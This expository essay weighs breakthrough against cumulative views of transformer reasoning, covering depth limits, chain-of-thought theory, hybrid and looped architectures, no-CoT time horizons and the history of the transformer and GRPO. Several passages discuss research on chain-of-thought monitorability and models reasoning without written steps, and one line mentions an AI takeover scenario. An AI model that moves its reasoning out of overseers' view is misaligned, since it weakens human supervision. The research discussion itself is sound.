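Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, show that about 4·log₂n + 5 layers are enough to track five cups through n swaps. They calculate that 32 layers, the depth of some small open models, can handle 107 swaps, and 80 layers about 440,000. Rounding up to whole rounds of merging lowers these figures to 64 and about 260,000. These are guaranteed minimums, so a cleverer arrangement might handle more swaps.

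They also trained transformers on 100 million sequences from a close variant of the puzzle, in which each move is equivalent to an even number of swaps. For each model, they recorded the longest sequence on which it was at least 95% accurate. Every five extra layers roughly doubled that length. According to their fitted curve, going from 6 layers to 24 raised the length from about 23 moves to about 310. Doubling the width of a six-layer model added only about seven moves. If that trend continued, a six-layer model would have to be around 500 trillion units wide to handle 310 moves.

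Whether developers enlarge a model by adding width or depth therefore matters a good deal for this kind of reasoning. Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that the ratio of width to depth hardly affected loss, but it makes a very large difference on the cup puzzle. Two models with nearly equal losses could differ greatly in how long a chain of steps they can follow in one pass.

A looped transformer can also gain depth without adding parameters, by passing the text through the same block of layers several times. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that one such model can track the cups through lists of any length if it repeats an eight-layer block about log₂n times. It can also tell whether a route connects two points in a network of n points, by checking for routes of up to two links, then four, then eight. But as *Looped Transformers* (2026) points out, the route-finding method needs workspace that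 grows as a power of n. Merrill and Sabharwal's version adds n³ blank tokens, or a million for a network of 100 points.

### Writing the order after each swap

A model can avoid the problem by writing down the order of the cups after every swap. It produces each new order by reading the previous one and applying a single swap, which takes the same few layers every time. A list of 10,000 swaps needs 10,000 written steps but no extra depth.

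Li and colleagues proved a general version of this. With T written steps, a transformer of fixed depth can simulate any circuit with T gates, however deep. At each step, the model looks up the values of a gate's inputs, computes the gate's output and writes it down. It can then read that output in the first layer, as if it had been part of the question. The steps need useful content, though. In an earlier experiment, a model that wrote only a row of dots before its answer did no better than when it answered immediately.

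The number of steps matters as well. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how a transformer's power grows with the length of its chain of thought. Combined with a later refinement, their results look like this:

| Written steps for an input of length n | What a fixed-depth transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
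| About log n | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| About n | Five cups, and any other task that needs only a fixed amount of memory, but nothing that takes much more than n² time |
| Up to any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

A few notes don't help, because a shallow circuit can check every possible set of notes in parallel and keep the one that the model would have written. If a model writes ten yes-or-no notes about 1,000 swaps, there are only 1,024 possible sets, but with 1,000 notes there are far too many to check.

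These proofs use some simplifying assumptions. Merrill and Sabharwal assume that each attention head spreads its weight equally over the highest-scoring positions and ignores the rest, and they slightly change how the model normalizes its numbers. Li and colleagues allow different parameters for each input length. The last row of the table also includes many computations that are too long to run in practice, since a chain of n³ steps for a 1,000-word question would be a billion steps long.

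In experiments, small transformers behaved much as the theory predicts. Li and colleagues trained one group of models to give only the final answer to the five-item puzzle. A second group was trained to predict every intermediate order but couldn't read its own predictions. A third group wrote down each order and read it back, and only this group did well. Without written steps, accuracy was mostly about 20%, the same as guessing one cup out of five. The second group had received the same intermediate answers during training as the third, so the third group's advantage came from being able to build on earlier results.

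### What the transformer gave up

A recurrent network, such as an LSTM, can track the cups easily. It keeps the current order in its hidden state and updates that order at each swap, so n swaps take n serial steps. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal found that a simple one-layer recurrent network learned a version of the puzzle at every length they tested, whereas transformers needed more layers for longer sequences.

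Merrill and colleagues proved that S4 and Mamba, two state-space models that many researchers expected to share this strength, are confined to TC⁰ like the transformer. These newer networks also carry a running summary through the text, but they update it more simply, multiplying each entry by its own factor and adding something new. Because multiplication gives the same result in any order, a computer can combine many updates at once, which makes training fast. The result of swapping cups, however, depends on the order of the swaps. Both models needed more layers as the sequences grew, but a single layer was enough when Merrill's team let each input mix the entries of the summary with one another.

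The LSTM's extra power probably makes it slower to run on parallel hardware. Merrill, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?*, compare how deep a circuit must be to imitate each kind of network on texts of 64,000 to a million tokens. The depth is proportional to about 16 to 20 for transformers, and probably to 256 to 400 for recurrent networks like the LSTM, even with limited precision. Those recurrent networks would therefore take 16 to 20 times as long to run on ideal parallel hardware.

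The transformer therefore trades serial computation within a pass for parallel training. Switching from LSTMs to transformers was the largest efficiency gain that Gundlach and colleagues found, but it reduced the number of dependent steps a network can take while reading a text. It is a clear example of a major architectural advance that did not expand what a network can compute in one pass.

This doesn't make LSTMs better reasoners, because an LSTM has to fit everything it has read into a summary of fixed size, while a transformer can look back at any earlier word. Many reasoning problems require both this kind of recall and the LSTM's ability to update its state at each word. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) shows that a network combining attention with a suitable recurrent component can represent both. Writing out intermediate steps also lets a transformer recover much of what it lost by giving up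 recurrence. The transformer can process all the steps of a worked solution in its training text in parallel, and has to take them one at a time only when it writes its own solution.

Merrill and Sabharwal suggested in 2022 that any architecture as easy to train in parallel as the transformer would have similar limits. Newer recurrent networks cast doubt on this. Merrill, Jiang and colleagues prove that DeltaNet and RWKV-7, whose updates do mix the entries of the summary, can solve problems at least as hard as the five cups. In theory, they take only about three times as long to run in parallel as a circuit for the cup problem. The transformer's limits were thus partly a result of the designs available in 2017, and later architectures strike a better compromise between parallel training and the range of problems a network can solve.

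### What training actually finds

Even when suitable parameters provably exist, training may not find them. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy* describes four tracking tasks of increasing difficulty, each based on a way a program can change a variable. The program may set x to 4 and never change it, overwrite x with a new value, add 5 to x, or swap x with another variable, as with the cups. When trained directly, transformers failed to generalize to much longer sequences even on the easiest task, and they didn't learn the hardest at all. Networks with recurrent parts generalized fully on the first three tasks and to a limited degree on the hardest.

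Training sometimes produces a legitimate shortcut. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) studies machines that change state with each symbol they read. It proves that shallow transformers can often replace a long series of these changes with a few parallel layers, and finds that ordinary training produces such solutions. A correct answer to a problem of many steps therefore doesn't prove that the model took those steps one by one.

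In other cases, a transformer can represent a solution but training does not find it. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal also tested a puzzle that has as many possible states as their five-item one but, unlike it, breaks down into stages of counting. Transformers still needed more layers for longer sequences. At the time, it was not known whether a fixed-depth transformer could represent the solution. The 2026 proof shows that one with idealized attention can, which makes it more likely that learning was the obstacle.

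Recurrent networks have the same problem. *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) trained several of the newer ones to track rearrangements of five items over sequences of 128 moves, then tested them on sequences of 512. All had low accuracy, though the proofs show that at least some of these designs could solve the task with the right parameters.

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy* reports that a range of leading commercial models from the Gemini, Claude and GPT families handled the two easiest kinds of tracking well but got worse on the two harder kinds as the sequences grew. On the hardest problems they were almost always wrong. Writing out every step would not guarantee success. The benchmark has sequences of up to 64,000 changes, and a model that averaged one mistake in 10,000 steps would almost never get through the longest ones without an error.

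### What the theorems lend to each view

The limit on what a transformer can compute in a single pass gives some support to the breakthrough view. Changes to normalization, position encoding or the optimizer may halve the compute needed for training, but any number of such changes would leave a fixed-depth transformer inside TC⁰. Letting the model read back its own intermediate results lifted the limit, and this needed no new architecture.

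Whether written steps count as a breakthrough depends on whether a practical amount of extra compute could have done the same job, and that varies with the problem. By Merrill and Sabharwal's formula, a transformer with 85 layers can track five cups through a million swaps in one pass, and developers can certainly build one that deep. Written steps are therefore a convenience for this problem, at least in theory. By contrast, a transformer can solve large systems of linear equations exactly with a long enough chain of thought, but unless a widely held conjecture is false, it cannot do so in one pass, even if its depth grows as a power of log n.

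The cumulative view requires that there be no ceiling below general reasoning, and the theorems on chain of thought remove the most obvious candidate for one. Eggsyntax concludes in *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* that the 2023 result means we "can't just rule it out as impossible", though the result doesn't show that models trained to predict text will learn to reason. This support for the cumulative view is modest, because a home computer from the 1980s, given enough memory, could also run any polynomial-time program, and nobody would have called it a general reasoner. Someone had to write the computer's programs, whereas a language model has to learn them in training.

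The theorems are also of little use in judging how transformers handle unfamiliar problems, which is half of what general reasoning means. Tracking cups takes many dependent steps, but the rule for each step is known in advance. Steven Byrnes's objection concerns cases where the model has to work out the rules for itself, such as learning linear algebra from a textbook it has never seen. He is right that a model has only a fixed number of layers for each word, but the proofs show that a model with the right parameters can use notes to compute far more than those layers could alone. He also predicted that real models would fail to understand their own notes. That depends on what training produces, so theorems about ideal parameters can't settle it.

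## Whether better architectures and pretraining raise reasoning

To find out how nine years of changes affected the reasoning of real models, researchers have to change one part of a model, keep the rest the same and test it. They have done this less often than one might expect, partly because developers made most of the changes for purposes other than better reasoning.

### What developers changed after 2017

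Developers made nearly all the architectural changes in published open models to save computation or memory.

| Change | How it works | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | Each token passes through only a few of many small networks | Less computation per token |
| Grouped-query attention | Several attention heads share one set of keys and values | Less memory for long texts |
| Latent attention | The model stores keys and values in compressed form | Less memory for long texts |
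| Sliding windows | Some layers attend only to recent tokens | Less computation on long texts |
| Attention sinks | A head can ignore the whole text if nothing in it is relevant | Better-behaved attention |
| Hybrid layers | Linear-attention or state-space layers replace some attention layers | Less memory and computation on long texts |

Kimi K2.5, an open mixture-of-experts model from China, has a trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion of them for each token. Skarupke notes that developers had to add an incentive for the model to use all its experts, because ordinary training doesn't provide one.

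The attention variants instead reduce memory use. As a transformer generates text, it stores the keys and values of every earlier token to avoid recomputing them, so the memory needed grows with the length of the text. If 32 attention heads share eight sets of keys and values instead of having one set each, this memory falls to a quarter. GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, alternates layers that attend to all the earlier text with layers that attend only to a short stretch of recent text.

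Linear attention goes further and, like a state-space model, keeps only a fixed-size summary. A hybrid keeps some ordinary attention layers to look up details the summary loses. Early in 2026, Skarupke thought that such designs "aren't really used yet" in open models. Since then, researchers have released Olmo Hybrid, and Amazon has released hybrids converted from Alibaba's Qwen3 transformers. *Priming* (2026) describes the conversion.

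Skarupke doesn't isolate the effect of any of these changes on reasoning. Samy Jelassi and colleagues isolated the effect of one, mixture of experts, in a 2024 paper, *Mixture of Parrots*. They added experts while keeping the number of parameters used per token fixed. The models kept getting better at memorizing, but their reasoning soon stopped improving. If the breakthrough view is right, we would expect this result from a change that saves compute.

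Savings in memory may still help reasoning indirectly. A model trained to reason can write tens of thousands of tokens before it answers, and it has to store keys and values for all of them. If each token's keys and values take a quarter of the memory, the same chips can hold a chain of thought four times as long. Skarupke makes a similar point about context length, where many small savings together let models do things they couldn't before.

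### Canon layers

Modest gains in reasoning are hard to detect when models train on ordinary text. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, a typical scale for academic research. Changing the random seed moved test scores by 2 to 4 percentage points, more than the 1 or 2 points that usually came from changing the architecture. Every model also failed a very easy two-step test. The prompt gave the birth years of three people, then named three more people and said which of the first three each shared a birth year with. The models could only guess when the second three were born.

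Allen-Zhu therefore trained small models on artificial tasks that each exercise one skill. To test reasoning depth, he gave a model a shuffled list of arrows, such as C→B, A→D, B→A, D→C, and asked which letter comes three steps after A. The arrows lead from A to D, then C, then B, so the answer is B. The real lists contain hundreds of arrows, some questions require 16 steps, and the model has to answer immediately.

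He gave the architectures about the same number of parameters, identical data in the same order, and the same number of training steps. Models the size of the smallest GPT-2 scored as follows:

| Task | Transformer | Linear attention | Mamba2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following 4 arrows in a list of 100 | 99% | 1% | 42% |
| Listing all that one item depends on, among 70 items | 92% | 42% | 72% |
| Arithmetic with ten operations | 66% | 56% | 96% |
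| Writing valid sentences in an invented grammar | 98% | 55% | 92% |

Neither data nor size can explain differences this large. But Allen-Zhu warns against reading the table as a ranking, because Mamba2, a state-space model, has a small component, missing from the other two, that mixes each token's representation with those of its neighbours. When he removed this component, Mamba2's performance fell to the level of linear attention.

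A Canon layer gives any architecture this kind of mixing. To use the arrow A→D, an ordinary transformer first has to record at D's position that A came just before it, and it uses a whole attention layer for this simple step. A Canon layer does the same with little computation, by adding to each token's representation a weighted sum of that representation and the three before it. Training sets the weights, though even random weights worked well.

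With Canon layers, transformers could follow chains two to four times as long. Their scores for handling many dependencies at once rose by about 30%, as did the length of arithmetic they could manage. Linear attention went from following one link in a chain to following four, which made it comparable to Mamba2. When every architecture had Canon layers, transformers could still follow chains twice as long as the others could.

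Averaging neighbouring tokens is a modest idea, yet it raised reasoning depth more than it raised anything else. This is good evidence that ordinary improvements can help reasoning. The averaging also accounts for much of the apparent advantage of Mamba2's state-space design, so anyone who compares whole architectures can easily credit the wrong part.

However, each model trained for a fixed time, and Allen-Zhu says his results measure how fast a model learns a skill, not whether it could ever learn it. A plain transformer might catch up with more training. In that case, Canon layers would make learning to reason more efficient, which is what the cumulative view needs, but they would not be a breakthrough. When models were trained on ordinary text, Canon layers helped the weaker designs, but no model passed the two-step birthday test. Allen-Zhu reports that early results from models of up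 to 8 billion parameters, trained on ten to twenty times as much text, agree with those from the artificial tasks.

Allen-Zhu argues that this kind of depth still matters when a model uses a chain of thought, even though the model can always write more steps, because the internal and written steps multiply. A model that can take four steps internally for each one it writes will cover 32 steps in eight written ones.

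### Hybrids after reasoning training

*Reasoning Primitives in Hybrid and Non-Hybrid LLMs* (Rawat, Flek and colleagues, 2026) examines whether architecture still matters once models can write out their steps. It compares Olmo 3, a transformer, with Olmo Hybrid. Both have 7 billion parameters and the same training data mixture and schedule. Rawat's team tested two versions of each model, one tuned to follow instructions and one with reasoning training.

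They used five artificial tasks. In one, the model works out a particle's final velocity after a chain of collisions, which it has to follow in order. In another, it calculates a variable that depends on several layers of other variables, so it mostly has to find the right earlier values. These are the scores with reasoning training:

| Task | Transformer | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| 32 particles, 32 collisions | 49% | 94% |
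| 32 variables in 32 layers | 56% | 30% |
| Closing brackets in the right order, best score | 67% | 79% |
| Closing brackets, worst score | 22% | at least 38% |

The two architectures did equally well on a fourth task, in which the model must give the value at a position after a series of swaps. Both scored near 100% on the smallest problems and fell towards chance on the largest. The fifth task was a version of the fourth with planets and their orbits. Both architectures did well on small problems, but as the problems grew, they increasingly ran out of room to answer, and the hybrid did so sooner.

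Written steps made the biggest difference. Both architectures scored between 27% and 40% on the collision task without reasoning training, which is close to guessing, and were nearly perfect on short chains after it. These results fit the proofs about the five cups. Rawat and colleagues conclude that a hybrid's main advantage may be efficiency.

The collision scores seem more telling, because the gap between 49% and 94% is large and both models could write out their steps. The gap is also in the direction that theory would suggest. On the variables task, which depends more on looking things up, the transformer did better. Changing the architecture thus improved one kind of reasoning and worsened another, which counts against the idea that such changes simply add up.

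One pair of models is limited evidence, though. Most of the failed attempts ended in what Rawat and colleagues call "doom loops", where the model repeated itself until its budget ran out, and slightly different training might prevent that. The reasoning versions of the two models may also have been trained differently. The hybrid's name includes "SFT" (supervised fine-tuning), which suggests that its training stopped at imitating worked examples, while the transformer's name has no such label.

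### Running the same layers again

Looped transformers give a more direct test of depth, because researchers can change the number of passes without changing anything else about the model. Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, released a looped model with open weights in November 2026. According to the company's *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026), the model runs its middle layers three times for every token. It has 26.4 billion parameters and uses 3.4 billion of them per token. Because it uses some of those three times, each token takes as much computation as using 5.4 billion parameters once each, about 60% more than a single pass.

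The company also released a research version that can run with different numbers of loops. It measured this version's time horizon, which is how long a person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. Without a chain of thought, the horizon was 16 seconds with one pass and 37 seconds with three. On a test of serial reasoning, the model kept improving up to ten loops, twice as many as it had trained with. More loops also shortened its chains of thought.

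The same parameters produced both the 16 seconds and the 37, so better data, more parameters or longer training can't explain the difference. Scores on some tests with very long inputs rose with the number of passes, but scores on factual knowledge did not, which suggests that extra passes don't make the model better at everything. This pattern agrees well with Merrill and Sabharwal's finding that depth, rather than width, limits how many dependent steps a transformer can follow in one pass.

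Looping may not count as an improvement in the sense of the cumulative view, because every loop adds to the computation needed for training, reading, writing and reinforcement learning (Ma, 2026, *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II*). A fair comparison would be with a model without loops that had the same training budget and uses the same amount of computation per token. The single-pass score may also make looping look more useful than it is, since a model built for several passes could do worse with one pass than a model designed for one.

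In Ma's work, looping advanced through small refinements. He changed how training varies the number of loops and how each loop takes in the original input. Both changes lowered perplexity at every model size from 100 million to 1.6 billion parameters. But lower perplexity doesn't establish that the changes helped the model reason, which is the purpose of looping.

### Small recursive models and the ARC puzzles

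Two very small looped networks attracted attention in 2025 by doing well on the ARC puzzles. The start-up Sapient Intelligence built the first, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, which has 27 million parameters. It pairs a network that updates slowly with one that updates quickly, a design inspired by the brain. Its developers reported about 40% on the first version of ARC, but ARC Prize, the organization behind the puzzles, measured 32% on a hidden set.

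ARC Prize then tested which of the model's components mattered. When its researchers replaced the paired networks with an ordinary transformer of similar size, the score came within about five percentage points of the original. The score depended far more on an outer loop, in which the model repeatedly refines its own answer, and on training with many altered copies of the example pairs from the test puzzles themselves.

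Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung then dropped the two-part design. Her Tiny Recursive Model, a single network with two layers and 7 million parameters, scored about 45% on the first version of ARC and 8% on the harder second version. The two-part design's inventors had thought it was the most important part of their model, but it turned out to be nearly unnecessary, as did the part of Mamba2 that its inventors had thought most important.

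These models show that a network with very few parameters can perform well through repeated refinement. They are weak evidence about general reasoning, because each network learns one kind of puzzle and trains on examples from the test puzzles. The networks can't read a sentence, and solving ARC grids doesn't show that their ability would carry over to other tasks.

### How much reasoning fits in an immediate answer

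All these experiments used small models or artificial tasks. Evidence from the strongest models is less controlled, but tests that require an immediate answer are particularly relevant. In these tests, reasoning training can't help a model by lengthening its chain of thought, so its performance depends much more on the network and its pretraining.

In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould, Woodruff and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 benchmarks, including tests of mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and tool use. They worded their prompts and restricted the output format so that no model could reason in writing before it answered. For each model, they fitted a curve of success rate against the time a person would need for a task, and used it to estimate the task length at which the model would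 succeed 50% of the time.

GPT-5.5's horizon was about three minutes, and the horizon doubled every 373 days (95% confidence interval: 167 to 691 days). At that pace, the horizon grows more than a hundredfold in seven years. As a check, Ward and colleagues measured difficulty by the smallest number of tokens that o3-mini, an older reasoning model, needed to solve each problem. GPT-5.5 could solve half the problems that took o3-mini about 1,500 tokens. By this measure, the horizon doubled every 437 days.

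In three minutes, a person can't do much original thinking but can work through a problem with several dependent steps. This trend is hard to reconcile with the claim that language models had used up most of their potential for reasoning by GPT-3.5, or with any view that better pretraining only makes a model sound more fluent.

The human times are a weak point. Ward and colleagues used measured times for some benchmarks, ran small trials for others, and used estimates by Claude Opus 4.7 for the rest. But the doubling time stayed roughly the same when they used only questions with measured times. It ranged from 246 to 387 days across subjects.

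Memorization is a more serious worry. Some of the benchmarks include factual recall, and Ward and colleagues accept that their figure tracks reasoning "imperfectly". A newer model may also have been trained on more problems of each type, and so recognize in one step an answer that a person has to work out.

The trend also shows that ordinary pretraining was not the main source of recent progress. With a chain of thought, horizons on software tasks doubled about every 182 days, twice as fast as without one. According to Ward and colleagues, the two trends separated after GPT-4 because most of the gains since then came from written reasoning.

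### Pretraining loss and unwritten reasoning

In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) studied how well people will be able to supervise future models by reading their reasoning. They found that models with lower perplexity after pretraining reasoned better without written steps. They also found that "some architectural changes", which they list separately from perplexity, improved such reasoning.

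OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that most other methods only harness an intelligence that comes from learning to predict a very large body of text. Thane Ruthenis holds nearly the opposite, that perplexity and general intelligence are different things. If unwritten reasoning improves as perplexity falls, Ruthenis is wrong at least about reasoning that fits into a few minutes.

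A correlation among one company's models is weak evidence by itself, because almost everything about those models improved with time, so outsiders have looked for the same relation elsewhere. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), draganover collects evidence that a base model's perplexity strongly predicts how well the finished model reasons without written steps. This evidence includes a check on 25 open-weight models, with perplexity estimated on one alignment team's code, documents and chat messages, according to Barlark's *Perplexity Goes Down, Model Goes Quiet* (2026), a summary written by an AI.

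According to Barlark, draganover also estimates that an unreleased OpenAI model has a horizon of 25 minutes without written steps, with a range of 15 to 50. Ward and colleagues had extrapolated that models would reach about 25 minutes only by 2030. Such a jump would fit the faster fall in OpenAI's loss that Cotra and Denain describe. But outsiders can't test an unreleased model, so the estimate presumably relies on the relation between perplexity and reasoning, in which case it can't help confirm that relation.

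Zvi Mowshowitz observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had almost the same loss in OpenAI's published figures, though they were released nearly three years apart. If pretraining loss determines how well a model reasons without writing out its steps, OpenAI's models should have made little progress at this in those years and then improved quickly in 2026. A single doubling time fitted to seven years of models from GPT-2 onwards could easily hide such a pause.

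The pause may not be real, however. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the published figures might not correct for this. If a new tokenizer splits the same text into 10% fewer tokens, each token carries more information, so an equally good model has about 11% higher loss per token, which could hide real progress. OpenAI also used a small sample of text for the measurement.

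Lower loss explains only part of the improvement in recent models. Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, compared newer open-weight reasoning models with older ones whose base models had the same perplexity. With perplexity held fixed, models improved 52% as fast as the best open models on Epoch AI's combined capability scale, with a confidence interval of 35% to 75%. The result is about capability in general and not only reasoning, but it suggests that a large share of progress comes from methods outside pretraining.

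### Separating architecture from data and scale

GPT-5.5 is far larger than GPT-2, trained on more and better text, differs in the details of its architecture, and went through several kinds of further training. Any of these differences could have lengthened its horizon. Reasoning training may have helped even when models answer immediately, because a model that practises thousands of worked solutions may learn to skip some of the steps.

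Loss doesn't separate the causes either, since developers can lower it with a bigger budget, cleaner data or a better design. If bigger budgets alone lengthened the horizons, the horizons would not be direct evidence about architecture. Better architectures could still have contributed by letting developers reach the same loss with less computation, provided that models with equal loss reason equally well.

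Allen-Zhu notes that Mamba models often reach a lower perplexity than transformers early in training, because they memorize quickly, but do badly on complex reasoning. Some architectures therefore seem to reason worse than others at the same loss.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra may be an example of the opposite. News reports describe it as a looped transformer, but OpenAI has not published its design, and Raschka (2026) treats this as a rumour in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*. According to Barlark's summary of draganover's analysis, Astra reasoned without written steps much better than its perplexity would predict. It was about 6.6 standard deviations above the line fitted to earlier models on one benchmark, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was about 8 standard deviations above the line on another. Astra looks normal in OpenAI's own analysis, but OpenAI included it when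 fitting the line, which pulls the line towards it.

If Astra does loop its layers, that suggests a change in architecture improved reasoning in one of the strongest models by more than the fall in loss can explain. Inkling's improvement with extra passes makes this plausible. But Astra's developers probably changed its data and later training as well, and an outsider can't tell how much each change contributed. OpenAI could find out by training two otherwise identical models, one with loops and one without, using the same total compute, and testing both on unfamiliar problems.

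## Whether the transformer and reasoning training were single leaps

Thane Ruthenis cites the transformer as an invention that nobody could have reached by small steps, while his critics count it as one item in a long series. Some people likewise describe reasoning training as a new paradigm, and others as the latest of many improvements. To count as a breakthrough, a method has to give models reasoning ability that no affordable amount of extra compute would have given the earlier method. A method can pass this test by combining old ideas or fail it despite being wholly original. The origin of its ideas does, however, affect whether anyone could have predicted it.

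### The parts of the transformer

Early neural translation systems joined two recurrent networks. An encoder read the source sentence and compressed it into a single list of numbers, whatever the sentence's length, and a decoder wrote the translation from that list. In 2014 researchers added attention, which let the decoder use the encoder's state for every source word and give the most weight to the relevant ones. Others soon applied attention within a single text, so that its words could draw on one another. Vaswani and colleagues cite uses of this method, called self-attention, in reading comprehension and summarization.

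Even with attention, these systems were slow because they still had to read one word at a time. The transformer removed this recurrence and, as *Word Alignment in the Era of Deep Learning* (2022) explains, used attention in three places: within the source sentence, within the translation, and between the two. Most of the transformer's other parts already existed.

| Part | Origin |
|---|---|
| Attention between two texts | Translation, 2014 |
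| Adam, the optimizer | General-purpose, 2014 |
| Residual connections | Image recognition, 2015 |
| Layer normalization | Mainly recurrent networks, 2016 |
| Self-attention | Reading and summarization, by 2016 |
| Several attention heads, and division by √dₖ | New in 2017 |
| Attention with no recurrence or convolution at all | New for translation in 2017 |

A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, so the layer only has to learn a correction. Together with normalization, it makes a deep stack of layers much easier to train. Even the new parts took a good deal of tinkering. According to a note in the paper, one author proposed replacing recurrence, another came up with the multiple heads and the scaling, and a third tested "countless model variants".

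Other groups were trying to get rid of recurrence at the same time. ConvS2S, for example, used convolutions, which combine each word with a small window of its neighbours. Vaswani and colleagues compared their system with such rivals by BLEU score, which measures how closely the wording matches human translations. These are the results from English to German:

| System | BLEU | Training operations |
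|---|---|---|
| Google's recurrent system | 24.6 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |
| ConvS2S | 25.2 | 9.6 × 10¹⁸ |
| Smaller transformer | 27.3 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Larger transformer | 28.4 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

ConvS2S had beaten the recurrent system with 2.4 times less compute. The smaller transformer used 2.9 times less compute than ConvS2S, and its gain in score over ConvS2S was nearly four times ConvS2S's gain over the recurrent system. On English to French, however, the smaller transformer scored lower than both, and only the larger transformer beat them. In 2017 the transformer was clearly the best of several new designs, but these figures don't show that it was far better than the others.

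### Scaling before the transformer

One reader defended Ruthenis by claiming that language models had no smooth scaling laws before the transformer, even though people had tried hard to make such models work. This is wrong, because Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) found such laws for LSTMs in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*. Their paper came out half a year after the transformer paper, but all their language models were recurrent.

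In 2017, researchers trained LSTMs with two and four layers, and a rather different recurrent network, on between 0.1% and 40% of a collection of about a billion words. For each amount of data, they looked for the model size that suited it. Loss fell as a power of the amount of data, with an exponent of about 0.066 for all three designs, so ten times the data cut the loss by about 14%. *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019) studied scaling in both LSTM and transformer language models.

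The same results also suggest that the transformer was unusual. Hestness and colleagues found that better architectures and optimizers lowered the whole curve without changing its slope, and wrote that they had "yet to find factors that affect the power-law exponent". In models that predicted one character at a time, changing the optimizer lowered the loss by about 5% at every size. Gundlach and colleagues later found that the transformer's curve was steeper than the LSTM's. If both findings hold, the transformer changed the slope, which none of the earlier improvements had done. The comparison is loose, though, because the first study plotted loss against data, while the second subtracted the irreducible loss and plotted the remainder against compute.

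Critics of Ruthenis also point to the best losses achieved over time. One of them fitted a line to the losses of the best LSTMs up to 2016 and found that the slope changed by less than 2× when transformers took over. Part of that change may be an artifact, because researchers began measuring loss differently at about the same time. He estimated that an invention that led to an AI takeover within a year, after years of little progress, would have to change the slope by about 8×.

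The smooth trend is good evidence that the transformer caused no sudden jump in performance. It is weaker evidence that the transformer was unnecessary, because the trend reflects both better designs and fast-growing budgets. If LSTMs gained less and less from extra compute, the trend would have flattened without a new architecture. It would still look smooth if the transformer arrived just in time to prevent that.

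### Whether LSTMs could have kept up

In an older online debate about how abruptly AI would advance, one participant argued that the transformer was a sudden leap for language modelling. Hardly anyone had trained an LSTM language model with more than 100 million parameters, he said, because larger ones gained little. He thought that without transformers, a company that spent $10 million on a recurrent GPT-3 would have found that it "didn't go anywhere", and language modelling would have become a mature technology.

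His opponent replied that nobody can observe what would have happened "by simply looking". LSTMs with attention were already popular by 2017, and researchers would have tried other designs. Later work gives this reply some support, since newer recurrent networks and hybrids train in parallel and compete fairly well with transformers. But their designers drew on years of experience with transformers, and we can't tell how long they would have taken without it.

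Gundlach and colleagues put the transformer's advantage over the LSTM at 352× for 2023 compute budgets, and found that it roughly doubles with each tenfold increase in compute. By a rough calculation, the advantage would be around 5,000× at 10²⁶ operations. If training compute grows 4.1-fold a year, LSTMs would reach the same loss about six years later. That is a substantial lead, but probably not enough to count as a new ability. The estimate also extends curves from very small models across ten orders of magnitude, and it concerns loss rather than reasoning.

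The transformer therefore fits neither account very well. Its design mostly combined existing parts in a new way, and a rival with a larger budget could have matched its early advantage. It came much closer to being a breakthrough later, as developers spent more on training.

### From scratchpads to o1

Reasoning training also built on a series of earlier results. In 2021 researchers trained language models to write intermediate results on a "scratchpad", much as children write down the digits they carry in long addition. In 2022 others found that large models would write out their reasoning without extra training if the prompt included a few worked examples, or even just the phrase "Let's think step by step". Writing out steps lets a transformer do more serial computation than its layers allow in a single pass.

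Another group showed in 2022 that a model can learn from its own reasoning. The researchers had the model attempt many problems, trained it on the solutions that reached the right answer, and repeated the process with the improved model. This method, the Self-Taught Reasoner, already contained the central idea of reasoning training. People have to supply the correct answers, but they don't have to write out the reasoning.

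*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced the reinforcement learning algorithm that DeepSeek later used for R1. The algorithm raised the score of a 7-billion-parameter model, already trained on worked solutions, from 46.8% to 51.7% on the MATH competition problems, a useful but modest gain. OpenAI released o1-preview seven months later without publishing its method. DeepSeek described a working method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

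### How DeepSeek-R1 learned

The algorithm is called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The simplest version of the recipe produced a model named R1-Zero, which started from the base model of DeepSeek-V3 and saw no worked examples in this stage. Training repeats these steps:

1. Take a question with a known answer, such as a mathematics problem, or one that a program can test, such as a coding task.
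2. Have the model write a group of separate answers, each with its reasoning. DeepSeek used 16.
3. Give each answer a reward. In the simplest case this is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. R1-Zero also received a reward for putting its reasoning and its answer in the required format.
4. Compute each answer's advantage, which says how much better it did than the rest of its group.
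5. Adjust the parameters so that the tokens in answers with a positive advantage become more probable and those in answers with a negative advantage become less so.

The advantage of answer i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

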